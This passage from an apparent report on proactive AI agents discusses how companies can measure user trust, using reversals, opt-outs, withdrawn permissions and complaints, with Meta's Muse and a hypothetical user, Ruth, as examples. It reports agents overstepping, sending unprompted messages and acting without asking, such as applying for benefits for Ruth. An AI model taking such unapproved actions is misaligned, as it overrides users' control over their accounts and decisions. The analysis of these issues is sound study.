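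The number of posts is a poor guide to how often Muse oversteps. Two dozen is very few compared with 10 million downloads, so most users may never have had such an experience. But the posts came from employees, many of them writing in a group set up for reporting problems, and ordinary users may not know what to look for. Employees also test versions that the public doesn't have.

Downloads are an equally poor measure of trust, because people download an app before they have seen it do anything. Meta promoted Muse heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use its other apps, and 10 million downloads is less than 0.3% of that number.

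Daily use is better evidence of trust, since by then people know the agent. They must be getting something from it, and a quarter is a high share. But daily use measures reliance, sometimes only for trivial things. Somebody who opens Muse every morning for the weather may never have given it access to a bank account. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) adds that a member of Meta's AI team blamed many of the stray messages on built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. If such messages bring people back to the app, they raise Muse's usage figures.

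Other companies also have to trust an agent before it can do much for its users, and download figures don't show whether they do. JPMorgan Chase has said it won't let agents into customers' accounts, and Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site.

If people let Muse do more without asking after six months of using it than they did at the start, that would be stronger evidence of trust. Even this would not account for intrusions they hadn't noticed, since those couldn't have reduced their trust.

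### What a company should track

A company that runs a proactive agent can learn a lot about users' trust from what they do after the agent acts, but any one measure of this behavior can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Share of completed actions that users undo | The action was unwelcome or wrong | Users can't reverse what they haven't noticed, or may find undoing it too much trouble |
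| Opt-outs | Share of announced actions that users stop, and share of users who turn off a type of action or the whole agent | Users don't want this action, or don't want the agent to take the initiative | People who just stop opening the app never formally opt out |
| Withdrawn permissions | Share of users who disconnect an account or start requiring approval | Users trust the agent less to keep to its limits | Some are only tidying their settings or changing banks |
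| Complaints | Complaints, support calls and corrections per 1,000 actions | The harm was serious enough to report | People with little time or confidence complain less |
| Unread reports | Share of reports of completed actions that users never open | Users aren't checking what the agent does | A user may trust the agent, or may have stopped paying attention |

A falling reversal rate is a good sign only if users are still reading the agent's reports, because users don't reverse actions they don't know about. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions and reports them all. Users open 400 of the reports and reverse 20 of the actions. The reversal rate is 2% of all actions, but 5% of those users know about. If the other 600 are similar, they include another 30 actions that users would have reversed had they read the reports.

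A count of complaints should include informal contacts, like the phone calls that alerted HMRC to its child benefit mistakes. An agent's users may complain in the chat, with a message like "why did you do that?", and the company should count these messages too.

All these figures need to be measured separately for each type of action. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, mostly in Germany, how much a car should do by itself for each of 14 functions. On a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 4, where the car acts alone, most functions averaged between 1 and 2, which meant a suggestion or an action that needs approval. But weather updates averaged 2.77 and starting a film only 0.53. If an agent's reversal rates were combined, a low rate for sorting mail could similarly hide a high one for messages to other people.

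The company should also compare what users permit before and after an unwelcome action. If 30% of the people who reverse an action restrict a permission within the next month, compared with 5% of similar users who had nothing to reverse, those actions probably reduced trust in the company. The company should record when users give the agent more freedom too, though some may choose "always allow" only to stop the agent from asking.

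The company cannot tell from a user's behaviour whether they doubt the agent's competence or its respect for limits, so it has to ask. "How often does it get things wrong?" and "How often does it do something you would have wanted to decide?" are better questions than "Do you trust it?" The company can then compare the answers with its records. If users believe the agent never acts without permission but the logs contain cases where it did, their trust is too high, and the company should correct this rather than count it as a success.

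Asking a language model to estimate users' trust is a poor substitute for asking users. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, AI judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it chose the user's preferred level of action only about half the time. The judges' trust ratings depended much more on the quality of an agent's work than on whether it had used the preferred level.

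### What Ruth's records would show

Suppose Ruth's assistant applies for food benefits without asking and sends her a report afterwards. The state approves the application and she starts receiving $100 a month. She opens the report, doesn't cancel the benefit and doesn't complain. The assistant has done well by most of these measures.

Three weeks later she disconnects her bank account. If the company asks why, she might say, "It filled everything in correctly. I just keep wondering what else it's sending people." Her trust in the agent's competence may well have risen, but she no longer trusts it to stay within its limits. The company will link her decision to the agent's unprompted action only if it looks for withdrawn permissions in the weeks after such actions.

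Without her bank records, the assistant can no longer see which bills she has paid. If that help was worth $20 a month to her, and applying without asking made her 15 percentage points more likely to disconnect the account, the expected loss over two years is $72. The company should add this $72 to the cost of acting without asking her when it sets the action threshold.
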